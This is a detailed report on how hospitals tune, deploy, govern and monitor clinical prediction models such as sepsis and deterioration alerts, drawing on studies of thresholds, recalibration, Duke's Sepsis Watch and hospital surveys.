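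Jang and colleagues applied this idea to VC-MAES, using 48,790 admissions to a 708-bed hospital in Yongin, South Korea. The model predicts unplanned transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests, and the data included 706 of these events. Earlier studies had suggested that staff can manage between 3 and 10 alarms a day per 100 patients, and alarm thresholds from 23 to 39 kept within that range. The researchers chose 29 and compared it with the thresholds given by four statistical methods. Youden's index and two similar methods gave 14 or 15, while the F1 score, which balances sensitivity against PPV, gave 60.

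| Method | Threshold | Sensitivity | PPV | Alarms per 100 patient-days | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | 15 | 78% | 1.2% | 19.2 | 255 minutes |
| Workload limit | 29 | 59% | 2.9% | 6.4 | 219 minutes |
| F1 score | 60 | 19% | 13.6% | 0.7 | 147 minutes |

In a hospital with 500 ward patients, moving the threshold from 15 to 29 would cut alarms from 96 to 32 a day. It would also lower sensitivity by 20 percentage points and shorten the average warning time by about half an hour.

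A working hospital would probably see more alarms than the study reported, because the researchers counted at most one alarm per patient per day and left out patients with orders not to resuscitate, many of whom would have had high scores. The model was in routine use at the hospital during the study, so staff may have prevented some of the events it predicted. The researchers did not measure whether patients did better with the new threshold. Six of the 12 authors work for AITRICS, the company that makes the model.

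The range of 3 to 10 alarms came from other hospitals, and Yongin's nurses might have given a different answer. *From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that the clinical team agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its example, a model scores each patient in a 20-bed intensive care unit six times a day. If 5% of the 120 daily scores raise an alert and the PPV is 20%, staff get six alerts a day, about five of them false. If staff will accept only two alerts a day and need one in three to be useful, at most 1.7% of scores can raise an alert and the PPV must be at least 33%. If no threshold meets both conditions, the hospital should not use the model.

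Setting the threshold by workload ignores the harm to patients whom the model no longer flags. If weighing the harms supports a threshold of 15 but staff can only handle the alerts at 29, the hospital has too few staff, and raising the threshold hides the shortage. The governance committee knows the hospital's capacity and can move staff, but it needs clinicians to explain what the extra missed cases would mean for patients. If it decides alone, it may choose the higher threshold and overlook the harm, because staff notice false alarms every day but rarely learn when the model has missed a patient.

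### Silencing repeat alerts

Once a model has raised an alert, the hospital can silence further alerts about the same patient for a fixed time, called a refractory period. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* describes tests of several such periods with P-WIN, a model for paediatric intensive care, to see how many alerts each would prevent and how many deteriorations would still have an alert in the 24 hours before. When the hospital later ran the model silently on current patients, the model scored them every 30 minutes and was allowed one alert every 12 hours. According to *P-WIN deployment*, the researchers had already fixed the threshold at the level that gave 80% sensitivity on older records, so that they could not choose whichever threshold looked best in the new test.

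A fixed silence can also block useful alerts, as the eight-hour silence that Tuttle and colleagues tested seems to have done. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a more flexible rule. The first score above the threshold opens an episode and raises an alert, and later scores in that episode raise no alert unless the risk climbs well above its opening level. The episode ends only after the risk has stayed below the threshold for some time, so a score hovering around the threshold doesn't raise a new alert at every crossing. This rule could let through some alerts that a fixed silence would block, but only if the patient's score keeps rising. The designers warn against presenting the drop in alerts as an improvement in the model, because its predictions don't change.

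In this design, acknowledging an alert silences further alerts for the rest of the episode unless the risk escalates. A nurse who clicks an alert away to get back to another patient could therefore silence further alerts for hours. Data teams can test a silencing rule on past records to count the alerts it would have blocked, but they need nurses to tell them what staff on a busy ward mean when they acknowledge an alert.

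### Recalibrating predicted risks

Recalibration corrects the predicted risks with a simple formula and leaves the model itself alone. The usual formula is

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk),

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p ÷ (1 − p). The data team estimates the intercept a and the slope b from local patients whose outcomes are known.

The simplest version keeps b at 1 and changes only the intercept, a, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount. With a = −0.7, the odds roughly halve. A predicted risk of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, which become 1 to 18, so the new risk is about 5%. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 33%. This is roughly the right correction for a model developed at a hospital where 4% of patients have sepsis and used at one where 2% do, if the patients are otherwise similar.

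*ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes a related correction for models that predict antibiotic resistance before culture results are back. Users enter the local rate of resistance, and the program adjusts its predictions to match. In a test with a local rate of 40%, the typical gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 20 percentage points to 6, and the models ranked patients as well as before. The correction depends on users entering an accurate local rate.

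The slope changes how spread out the predicted risks are. As *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) explains, a slope below 1 means the original predictions were too extreme, a sign of overfitting (the model has learned chance patterns in its training data). A slope above 1 means they were not extreme enough. With a = 0 and b = 0.72, a predicted 90% becomes 83% and a predicted 5% becomes 11%. According to *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, correcting the intercept alone is usually not enough for a model built from a small sample, because such a model is probably overfitted.

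A correction made for one hospital may not suit another. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), researchers recalibrated a model that predicts death in intensive care, using records from the database they had built it on. The calibration slope, ideally 1, was between 0.90 and 0.98 on that database but 0.72 on patients from a different one. The correction still removed most of the error, since the uncorrected model predicted worse than a program that gave every patient the average risk.

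A poor slope is not a reason to abandon a model immediately. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* discusses a breast cancer model whose slope in a new country could be anywhere from 0.41 to 1.58, and recommends trying a separate baseline rate for each country before discarding the model.

As long as b is above zero, recalibration keeps patients in the same order of risk, so the AUROC stays the same and a poor ranking is not corrected. If the hospital adjusts the alert threshold to match, the same patients also get alerts. With a = −0.7, a threshold of 10% on the corrected risk selects the same patients as a threshold of 18% on the uncorrected risk. Recalibration matters when clinicians read the score as a risk, or when the hospital sets its threshold by weighing harms. The ranking can change if the data team fits a separate formula for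 each group of patients, as in the diagnosis-based study, because a patient in one group may then overtake a patient in another.

The data team estimates a and b, but clinicians have to judge whether the recorded outcomes are right. Suppose a hospital misses half of its sepsis cases. The model's predictions will look twice as high as they should be, the data team will find an intercept of about −0.7, and the recalibrated model will underestimate everyone's risk. The calibration plot will still look excellent because it uses the same recorded outcomes.

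### Retraining on local records

*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* shows how refitting a model's parameters on local records differs from recalibration. Researchers in China tried three ways of updating a model that predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery. The table gives some of the weights. Positive weights raise the predicted risk, and negative weights lower it.

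| | Original | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.465 | −3.119 | −3.412 | −1.914 |
| Age | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Open-chest surgery | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.666 | −0.917 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.204 | 1.543 |
| AUROC | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.703 |

Changing the slope multiplied every weight by about 1.34. Refitting changed each weight separately, so open-chest surgery now lowers the predicted risk and kidney disease counts ten times as much as before. The AUROC rose by only 0.009, far less than the width of its uncertainty range (0.644 to 0.762). The data team can't tell from the AUROC whether the new weight for open-chest surgery is a fluke, but a surgeon might recognise it as one or know why these operations are safer at this hospital.

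*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that, when a model was updated repeatedly over time, refitting it never did better than recalibrating it. Refitting often needed far more data to do as well, because it has more parameters to estimate. It may help more when a model ranks patients badly, since recalibration can't improve the ranking.

Retraining also takes more work. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes that it needs reliable outcome labels and a full new round of validation. Starting from the developer's parameters takes less work than starting from scratch, and the review describes this approach as well suited to hospitals with few labelled records.

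A data team that retrains a model without clinicians can make it reproduce the hospital's habits. If doctors there often recognise sepsis late, and the label dates sepsis from their orders, the model will learn to raise late alerts. It will also score well when the team tests it against the same label. Clinicians can catch this by reading the records of some patients whom the model supposedly flagged in time.

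### Too few patients to tune on

Small hospitals may not have enough data even for recalibration. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a city hospital in Tennessee and two smaller hospitals in the same network, both in mostly rural areas. All three use a model that predicts unplanned readmission. Each needed between 14,000 and 16,500 records to estimate the intercept and slope reliably, according to a published guideline on sample size. The city hospital had about 42,300, but the smaller hospitals had 3,187 and 905.

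Recalibrating the model on each small hospital's own few records improved calibration on average, but the results varied more. Pooling the records of all three hospitals made little difference, because the city hospital supplied at least 88% of them, so the pooled correction fitted that hospital's patients. Copying each small hospital's records until there were enough worked for the hospital with 3,187 records. It didn't work for the one with 905, probably because the formula overfitted to the same few patients, repeated many times.

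Brown and colleagues then used a US intensive care database to test whether artificial patient records could fill the gap. They conclude that records generated by deep learning can help, but their results are mixed. For one group of small hospitals with too few patients in the southern states simulation, the best artificial data left the model 0.39 away from perfect calibration on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.77 using the group's own data. But pooling the real records of all the hospitals did better, at 0.16, as did using the main hospital's correction unchanged, at 0.20. For two of the three small groups in the north-east, the hospitals' own records worked better than artificial ones.

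Rare conditions make the shortage worse. The simulation plan in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) includes recalibration on just 100 local patients, and an attempt counts as failed if none or all of them have the condition. When 3% of patients have it, a sample of 100 contains three cases on average, and about one sample in 20 contains none.

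If a small hospital has a data team, the team can see that a model fits badly but may need help from the larger hospital in its network, which has the staff and data to fix it. The larger hospital may not notice the problem, because the model's average performance across the network mostly reflects the larger hospital's own patients.

### Checks by patient subgroup

A model can look well tuned overall and still work badly for some patients, as Epic's version 2 did for older people in the Boston-area test. Wong and colleagues compared the same model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity at four health systems. Performance varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they found no other major differences.

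Even a large dataset can include too few patients for such checks to be precise. MetroHealth had 103,818 stays in the study, but only 30 of its patients with sepsis were Asian. If the model had flagged 18 of those 30, its measured sensitivity would have been 60%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%.

One remedy is to give a small group more weight in training, or to enlarge it with copied or artificial records. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, tested these methods in simulations with two groups of patients. When the inputs predicted the outcome the same way in both groups, the methods only added noise. When the relationship differed between groups, extra weight and copied records improved the AUROC for the smaller group, while artificial records from a neural network had much less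 effect. Sensitivity improved less consistently. Kumar and Rose also cite earlier work in which copying the records of patients with a rare outcome produced models that overestimated its risk.

A data team therefore needs to ask clinicians whether a disease presents differently in the smaller group. Clinicians can also say which groups to check. A data team that decides alone will probably use the categories already in the record, such as age and sex, and could miss patients on drugs that suppress fever or slow the pulse. Bakumenko and colleagues recommend confirming the groups with clinical experts when it is unclear which ones matter.

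### A tailored sepsis model in two children's emergency departments

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) evaluates a commercial sepsis model that a US children's health system adapted for two emergency departments. An alert interrupted the nurse when a child's score passed the threshold, and clinicians then called a sepsis huddle. The researchers tested the model with the threshold and alert timing used in practice. It performed worse than the vendor had reported, a gap they attribute to local workflows, record-keeping and patients.

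They also compared visits before and after the hospitals introduced it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 268,102 | 331,061 |
| Visits with sepsis | 741 (0.28%) | 1,114 (0.34%) |
| Average time to first antibiotic | 112 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Deaths within 30 days | 45 (6.1%) | 52 (4.7%) |
| Admitted to intensive care | 87% | 84% |

Children also received their first rapid dose of intravenous fluid 16.7 minutes sooner, which was the only statistically significant change. The change in antibiotic timing was borderline, and the fall in deaths could be due to chance. Days alive outside intensive care worsened from six to five, but this change was also not significant.

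The comparison has no control group, so anything else that changed between 2021 and 2024 could have affected the results. Staff also found sepsis in a larger share of visits after the alerts began. If the additional cases were milder, the death rate would have fallen even if no child's treatment had improved. The study cannot show what the tailoring contributed, because it compared the adapted model with no model. It does show that a model can be less accurate than advertised at a hospital where treatment still speeds up, perhaps because the huddle brings clinicians to the bedside sooner.

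### Building a new model with clinicians and an AI agent

If no existing model suits its patients, a hospital can build one. Clinicians and data scientists usually spend a long time on this, much of it deciding which inputs to include and how to define them. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, tried to shorten the process at the University of California, San Francisco, with a method called HACHI. An AI agent based on a large language model reads clinical notes and proposes yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient lost consciousness. It answers the questions for every patient, fits a simple weighted sum of the answers and keeps the questions that predict best. Clinicians and data scientists then review the result and change the instructions or the data before the next round.

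One team built a five-question model to identify traumatic brain injury in children who came to the emergency department with a head injury. The first version had an AUROC of 0.92, which surprised the team. One question was whether the child had a brain bleed, which doctors usually learn only from a scan. The team found that many of the children had already been diagnosed at other hospitals, and removed those children from the data. Another question was whether the notes mentioned a standard test of consciousness, which reflected doctors' note-taking more than the child's condition. An automated process optimized only for AUROC would have kept both questions.

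The second version had an AUROC of 0.90, but a normal result on the consciousness test raised the predicted risk. The data scientists then let the agent keep a question only if its weight pointed in the direction the language model predicted. This removed the odd result, but the check for medical sense now depended on the language model, and the rule could also exclude a surprising but true finding.

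The team then compared two hospital campuses and found an AUROC of 0.93 at Oakland but only 0.71 at Mission Bay. Oakland had supplied three-quarters of the patients, and it receives more serious cases. After the team weighted both campuses equally, the AUROC rose to 0.80 at Mission Bay and stayed at 0.93 at Oakland. Giving the smaller site more weight helped here, although copying records had failed at the smallest hospital in Tennessee.

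A second team, which included an anaesthetist, built a model to predict kidney injury after general surgery. The agent's first version had an AUROC of 0.60 because its instructions mentioned only the patient's characteristics. The team told it to consider the type of operation too, and the AUROC rose to 0.70. Tighter definitions raised it to 0.73. On patients from a later period, the three versions had AUROCs of 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76, so considering the type of operation still improved predictions, but tightening the definitions did not.

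The teams spent one to two hours on each review and needed three or four rounds. Running the agent for longer without them brought no significant improvement, which suggests that the gains came from their feedback. Feng and colleagues also report that the final models outperformed those built from a single list of risk factors. For brain injury, the AUROC was 0.91 against 0.88. But they drew up those lists with an AI tool in place of the clinical expert, so the study does not show that HACHI beats a team of clinicians working in the usual way.

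All the patients came from one institution's past records, and the teams saw the models' test results after each round, which may have made the later versions look better than they are. No clinician has yet used either model on current patients. Half the patients in the kidney dataset had the injury, because the researchers selected equal numbers with and without it. If 5% of a hospital's surgical patients develop kidney injury, a patient the model scores at 50% has a risk of about 5%. The data team would have to lower the model's intercept by about 2.9 before a doctor could read the score as a risk.

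## Case studies and surveys of how hospitals divide the work

Researchers who follow one model at one hospital can describe how a nurse came to phone doctors about alerts, but can't tell how many other hospitals do the same. Surveys cover thousands of hospitals but record only what someone at each one reports. The fullest case study is of Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model that Duke University's health system built for its own emergency department and began using in November 2018.

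### How nurses came to handle the alerts at Duke

Duke had already tried automatic warnings. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that an earlier alert could appear more than 100 times a day for a single high-risk patient, and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. Patient outcomes did not improve. Duke's clinicians thought that doctors usually recognised sepsis and that most failures in care came from incomplete follow-up. Consistent with this view, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, 2020) reports that in mid-2018 only 51% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department had antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours. The project team therefore wanted a tool that would track each patient's treatment as well as raise alerts.

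The team decided that staff who were already tired of alerts should not receive more of them. It gave the job to the rapid response nurses, who worked in critical care, knew sepsis well and already moved around the hospital to see very sick patients. The work then went as follows:

1. Every hour, the model scores each patient in the emergency department. A separate program checks every five minutes whether anyone already meets the definition of sepsis.
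2. A rapid response nurse sees these patients on a tablet, in red if their score is above 60% and in black if they meet the definition.
3. The nurse phones the emergency physician in charge of each red or black patient.
4. The physician decides whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis. If so, the nurse tracks the treatment and writes a note for the doctors who take over on the ward.

The nurse had no authority to diagnose or treat sepsis and was instructed to call the physician about every patient the app marked red or black, so the nurse was not supposed to filter any out. The physician did the human review by phone, without seeing the app.

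Before the launch, about seven patients a day on average were at high risk and about 14 met the definition of sepsis, which would mean about 21 calls a day. The PPV at the 60% threshold was 20%, so the scores were not percentage risks, and neither were those of Epic's model.

Clinicians and the data team set the threshold together. They agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour, and ran the model silently for three months. To check that the threshold made sense, clinical leaders read the records of 50 flagged patients 72 hours after the event. They had instructions to contact the ward if they found a patient who needed immediate help.

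This work took about 8,000 hours of staff time, or roughly four people working full-time for a year. The estimate leaves out the students and trainee doctors who helped. Sendak warns that hospitals without their own technical and clinical experts may face higher costs.

### The work nobody had planned

Rapid response nurses and emergency physicians had rarely dealt with each other before Sepsis Watch. The team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building contacts between them in the month before the launch, but in the first few weeks some physicians still didn't know why the nurses were calling. The calls also went against the usual hierarchy, because a nurse from another department was suggesting a diagnosis to a doctor. PS News (2023) describes this challenge to the balance of power between doctors and nurses as one of the main problems researchers recorded.

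*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that some doctors were indifferent to the calls or suspicious of them. The nurse Dina Sarro said that when they asked why the model had flagged a patient, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm."

The developers chose not to include explanations with the model's scores. Sendak and colleagues give several reasons: the treatment rules are much the same whatever causes the sepsis, experts often disagree about who has it, and doctors routinely use laboratory tests without knowing how they work. These are reasonable arguments, but doctors who doubted Sepsis Watch asked the nurse, whereas they can ask the laboratory about a blood result.

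Elish and Watkins followed Sepsis Watch for two years and found that nurses did most of the work of fitting the tool into the hospital. *Repairing Innovation*, their report, calls this "repair work". Data & Society, the think tank that published the report, describes some of this work in *Disruption and Repair*. Nurses used what they knew of the team's schedules, gauged physicians' moods by asking how they were, and drew on their own clinical knowledge. Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue such work. A hospital that copied the tablet and the phone calls but gave its nurses no time for repair work might get a different result.

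The nurses also prompted changes to the tool. They had started keeping notes on paper alongside the app, so the developers lengthened the app's comment field and added a mark for treatments that a doctor had ordered but nobody had yet given. The nurses at first passed treatment reminders through the charge nurse who managed arrivals, but switched to calling the patient's bedside nurse because the reminders needed to reach the person who would give the drug.

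The study offers only a little evidence on whether human review improved on the model. From their observations and usage data, Sendak and colleagues concluded that staff may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted their trust with experience. They do not report how often physicians dismissed an alert about a patient who had sepsis, or accepted one about a patient who didn't. Even with those figures, it would be hard to tell what physicians were judging, because a physician who agreed to start treatment had heard about the patient from an experienced critical-care nurse and might have agreed with the nurse whatever the score was.

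Most of what is known about Sepsis Watch comes from the people who built it. Several are named inventors of the model, which Duke licensed to a company in which they held no shares. The anthropologist had independent funding, and the research drew on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation, but she also co-wrote the developers' paper. All of the work took place at one large teaching hospital with its own innovation institute. The 2020 paper reports no results on patients' health.

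### From page to bedside in Duke's deterioration model

In May 2025, Duke switched on a newer model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate within 12 hours. It covers step-down units, for patients who need closer watching than an ordinary ward provides but not intensive care. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation describes the work at Duke Raleigh Hospital, which joined in January 2026:

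1. **Page.** The model updates each patient's risk every 20 minutes. If the risk is above the threshold, the system pages a nurse on the hospital's rounding team, who visits patients across several units. The page gives the patient's record number, bed, risk category and time of prediction. The system then sends no more pages about that patient for six hours.
2. **Chart review.** The nurse reads the patient's record.
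3. **Bedside assessment.** The nurse briefly examines the patient.
4. **Escalation.** If the patient is actively deteriorating, the nurse calls a rapid response and confers with the attending physician, and brings in critical care if necessary. If the nurse is worried but the patient is not yet deteriorating, she tells the bedside nurse and the doctor on first call.
5. **Follow-up.** After either kind of escalation, the nurse adds the patient to her rounds for the next 24 hours and writes a note in the record.

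Sepsis Watch nurses had to phone a doctor about every high-risk patient, but a Raleigh nurse examines the patient first and can tell the doctor what she saw. This should spare doctors many false alarms and make the conversation easier. It also gives the nurse more responsibility, because a patient she wrongly judges to be well may not see a doctor.

The page still doesn't include the reason the patient is at risk. The institute plans to add flags for particular clinical patterns, which would give nurses part of the explanation that Sarro lacked.

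By mid-April 2026, the model had sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays at Duke University Hospital, and 190 pages about 73 stays at Raleigh. That is nearly three pages per stay at both hospitals, so many pages concern patients whom a nurse has already assessed. Raleigh's lead nurses are comparing the number of pages with the number of notes their colleagues write to find out whether the repeat pages have any effect. Nurses at the university hospital have already helped lengthen the pause after each page from four hours to six and exclude patients on comfort care. The institute gives that hospital's rate as 8.7 pages a day, while the total works out to an average of about 12 a day since launch, so these changes may have reduced the rate.

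A third hospital, Duke Regional, tested the model on its own patients before the planned launch in spring 2026. The model logged 119 notifications in five departments from January to March, and staff compared them with nurse consultations, rapid response calls, cardiac arrests, transfers to intensive care and deaths. The hospital will set its own thresholds based on these results and how many patients its nurses can see.

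The institute has published no results on whether patients do better. It hopes to reduce deaths, transfers to intensive care and rapid response calls. The number of calls is a doubtful measure, because under the workflow nurses are supposed to call a rapid response when they find a patient deteriorating. If they find more such patients in time, the number could go up.

### Who approves a model and who can switch it off

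Senior leaders at Duke approved the Sepsis Watch project, and a governance committee then ran it from month to month. The committee included nursing, medical and administrative leaders from the emergency department and the wards, and every change to the tool or the workflow needed its approval. According to Sendak, its four goals were to promote use of the app, train staff, report on patient numbers and treatment, and plan for the period after the pilot. Promoting the app was the first of these goals, which made it awkward for the same committee to decide whether to withdraw it.

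Its weekly report covered how many patients appeared in the app, how long they waited there and how many received treatment on time, but not false alarms or missed cases. The developers monitored the model's inputs and outputs on a screen in their office, under the motto "we built it, we own it". The committee therefore depended on the developers to tell it if the model was failing.

Duke had two safeguards against this. Before launch, the clinical team registered a trial with target improvements and discussed turning the system off if it missed them. An external board that included senior clinical researchers and the chief nursing officer oversaw safety. Staff also received a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, modelled on a medicine label, which says to stop using the model if clinical staff raise concerns or its performance deteriorates. The sheet doesn't say how serious the concerns must be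 or who decides.

The institute tested the newer deterioration model differently, checking its predictions on current patients throughout 2024 before anyone acted on them. Duke Regional has added its own local check. The nurses who answer the pages have a lot of influence over the settings. The institute's account describes how hospitals adjust the model but gives no conditions for withdrawing it.

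Small hospitals have to do this with far fewer people. Batchelder and Dale (2026) describe the AI committee at North Country Hospital in Newport, Vermont, a critical access hospital (a US category for small, remote hospitals). They want a process for evaluating tools, approving suitable uses, monitoring results and explaining how the hospital reached its decisions. AI also enters hospitals through billing, scheduling, note-taking and functions built into the electronic record. A small hospital's committee may have to consider a sepsis model and a billing program in the same meeting, whereas Sepsis Watch had its own committee.

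The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2024) recommends standard procedures for assessing risk, clear lines of accountability and a central record of how the hospital tested each tool. Practice varies even among teaching hospitals. Researchers whose interviews are cited in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* found three types of governance, which they called well-defined, emerging and interpersonal. A hospital's type depended on its resources.

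Hospitals generally give more attention to approving tools than to checking them afterward. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that almost every health system now has a committee and a validation step for new tools, but that the harder question is who checks the same tool 18 months later.

### What hospitals say about their own testing

In the 2024 survey behind ASTP's figures, hospitals that use predictive models also reported how many of those models they had tested. The table shows the percentage of these hospitals that gave each answer.

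| | Tested for accuracy | Tested for bias | Monitored after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a few models | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| Most or all models | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Don't know | 15% | 21% | 18% |
| **By type of hospital** | | | |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |

The figures by hospital type appear to use the stricter count of most or all models, because they are consistent with the national averages in that row.

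Very few hospitals said they tested none of their models. For accuracy, 82% tested at least a few and 15% didn't know, leaving about 3% that tested none. The survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the sepsis model, the nurse who answers its alerts probably doesn't either.

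Published figures also differ because researchers count differently. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports from the 2023 survey that 61% of hospitals with predictive models tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. ASTP's accuracy figure for the same year is 80% if it includes hospitals that tested only a few of their models, and 63% if it includes only those that tested most of them. The lower figures in the press probably come from a method close to the stricter count.

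Only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 86% of hospitals in a larger system. The independent hospitals that used it were also much less likely to test it, and the gap in accuracy testing grew from 22 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2024. Size alone made less difference, since 65% of small hospitals and 74% of large ones tested most of their models for accuracy. A small hospital in a network can often use the network's data team, while an independent one has to find its own.

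The wording of the question may exaggerate this advantage. Hospitals could count any test that used data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could answer yes because its network had tested the model on patients in the city. Brown and colleagues found in their Tennessee study that such a test can hide poor calibration at the smaller hospitals.

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of published studies, concludes that most hospitals lack the trained staff and infrastructure to oversee AI continuously. This shortage fits the survey's pattern, but the reviewed studies do not establish that the shortage causes the other failings the review describes.

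The newest survey, from 2025, covers adoption but not testing. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI. The 2024 figure was 71%, but the difference doesn't show that use has fallen, because the two figures were calculated differently. The 2024 figure left out hospitals that answered "don't know", while the new one counts them as not using AI and also includes models outside the electronic record. After allowing for other differences between hospitals, Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in a larger system were 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI, and those with Epic's record system were 21 points more likely. Critical access hospitals were eight points less likely.

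Hospitals in the survey also reported who was accountable for evaluating models, and they could name more than one group. The most common answer was a committee for predictive AI, at 66%, followed by department leaders at 60%, a committee for clinical decision support at 56%, a senior executive at 55% and IT staff at 41%. A quarter of hospitals named four of these and another 13% named all five, so 38% named at least four, which is higher than the quarter that Healthcare Dive reported. ASTP compares this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and auditors each have a separate job in checking a financial model. The hospital survey did not cover what each group does, however, and when several groups are accountable, each could assume that another is checking.

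Nobody verified these answers. A hospital could report that it had "tested for accuracy" after running a model silently for three months or after seeing one AUROC on a vendor's slide, as long as the data were local. About half of the hospitals replied in 2024. The researchers weighted the replies to match the national mix of hospitals by size, ownership and location, but weighting can't correct the bias if hospitals with good oversight were more willing to answer.

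### Guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI

CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* lists measures that developers and hospitals can use before and after a sepsis model goes live. The list is more detailed than CHAI's 2025 guidance with the Joint Commission.

Some of its advice addresses problems found in validation studies. It suggests measuring performance again after excluding patients already on antibiotics. It recommends reporting the PPV at a sensitivity of 90%, which would bring many more false alerts than the 60% at which Wong and colleagues compared hospitals. It also proposes an automated search for groups of patients for whom the model performs poorly, in case nobody thought to check them.

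After launch, hospitals can compare how many patients with false alerts received antibiotics during silent running with how many did once staff could see the alerts. A rise would suggest that the alerts were causing unnecessary treatment. Hospitals can also track staff's reasons for dismissing alerts, since a change in those reasons may be an early sign that the model has deteriorated. The framework recommends giving clinicians a contact for reporting problems, because a change in the electronic record can break a model without setting off any automatic check.

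CHAI favours having a person screen each automated alert, arguing that this makes the process more transparent, but cites no study to support this. Its list counts overall accuracy as a safety measure, although CHAI warns in the entry on positive predictive value that accuracy can mislead when a condition is rare.

For each measure, the framework has blank spaces for how often to check it, whether the developer or the hospital should check it, and when one should notify the other of a significant change. A developer and a hospital could therefore both follow the framework while each expected the other to measure the false alarm rate.

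### Who usually makes each decision

The table shows which party usually makes each of the seven shared decisions. ASTP's survey covered only evaluation, so the other rows are based on individual cases, mainly at large teaching hospitals, and on how Epic divides the work with its customers.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | Commonly unassigned? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | The developer, or clinicians if the hospital builds the model | **Partly:** checking that a bought model's label fits local patients |
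| Inputs | The developer chooses them and the data team maps them | **Partly:** warning the data team when record-keeping changes |
| Threshold | Clinical leaders and the data team | No |
| Who receives the alert | Nursing and medical leaders | No |
| Expected response | Nursing and medical leaders, with the staff who will respond | **Partly:** explaining scores to doctors who doubt them |
| Monitoring | The data team, or several bodies at once | **Yes:** who checks, how often and whom they tell |
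| Switching off | The governance committee, at least on paper | **Yes:** what would trigger it and who can act at once |

Hospitals are clearest about who makes the decisions they can't avoid before launch. Somebody has to choose a threshold and a recipient before a model can send a page, but the model can then run for years without anyone monitoring it.

Oversight of a model's inputs is a less obvious gap. Sendak points out that the engineers who maintain a data source are often separate from those who maintain the model that uses it. If the laboratory changes the units of a test, its staff will know that day, but they may not know that a sepsis model uses the result.

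## Monitoring studies: how errors are found after a model goes live

A model can become less accurate even if nobody alters it, because patients, clinical practice, devices, coding and the data that reach the model all change (*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, 2026). This is usually called drift. Monitoring studies look for drift and other errors in models that hospitals already use. Hospitals have little research to guide their choice of monitoring method. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on specific methods as sparse and heterogeneous.

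### Five sources of error

An error in a working model can have any of five sources, and the right repair depends on which it is.

- The data feed breaks. Suppose the laboratory starts reporting lactate in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre. A normal result of 1 becomes 9, and the model scores a stable patient as if he were in severe shock.
- The patients change. A hospital that opens a cancer ward admits more people whose illness can look like sepsis.
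- Clinical practice changes. If the emergency department begins testing lactate in everyone with a fever, an order for the test no longer shows that a doctor is worried, but a model that uses such orders will still raise the score.
- Coding changes. After a campaign to document sepsis more fully, the recorded rate might rise from 4% of stays to 5% with no change in the patients. The model's measured accuracy then changes because the outcome label has changed.
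- The model was wrong from the start. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan. A chart that compared each year only with the year before could have stayed flat at that level, and nobody would have seen a problem.

Retraining a model on data from a broken feed can make the problem worse. If the data team retrains the model on lactate results in the wrong units, the new model will fail as soon as somebody corrects the units.

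### What each check catches, and how late

The delays in this table are rough and assume a hospital with 10,000 stays a year.

| Check | What it catches best | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input checks | Broken feeds, changed patients | Hours to weeks | Changes in what the inputs mean |
| Alert-rate chart | Broken feeds, changed patients | Days to weeks | Whether the alerts are right |
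| Calibration over time | Changed practice, changed coding | Months | The cause of the change |
| Chart review of missed cases | A model or label that was always wrong | Weeks to months | Little, but few records get read |
| Clinicians' overrides | A rise in false alerts | Days to weeks | Patients who never had an alert |
| Incident reports | Single serious failures | Unpredictable | Gradual decline |

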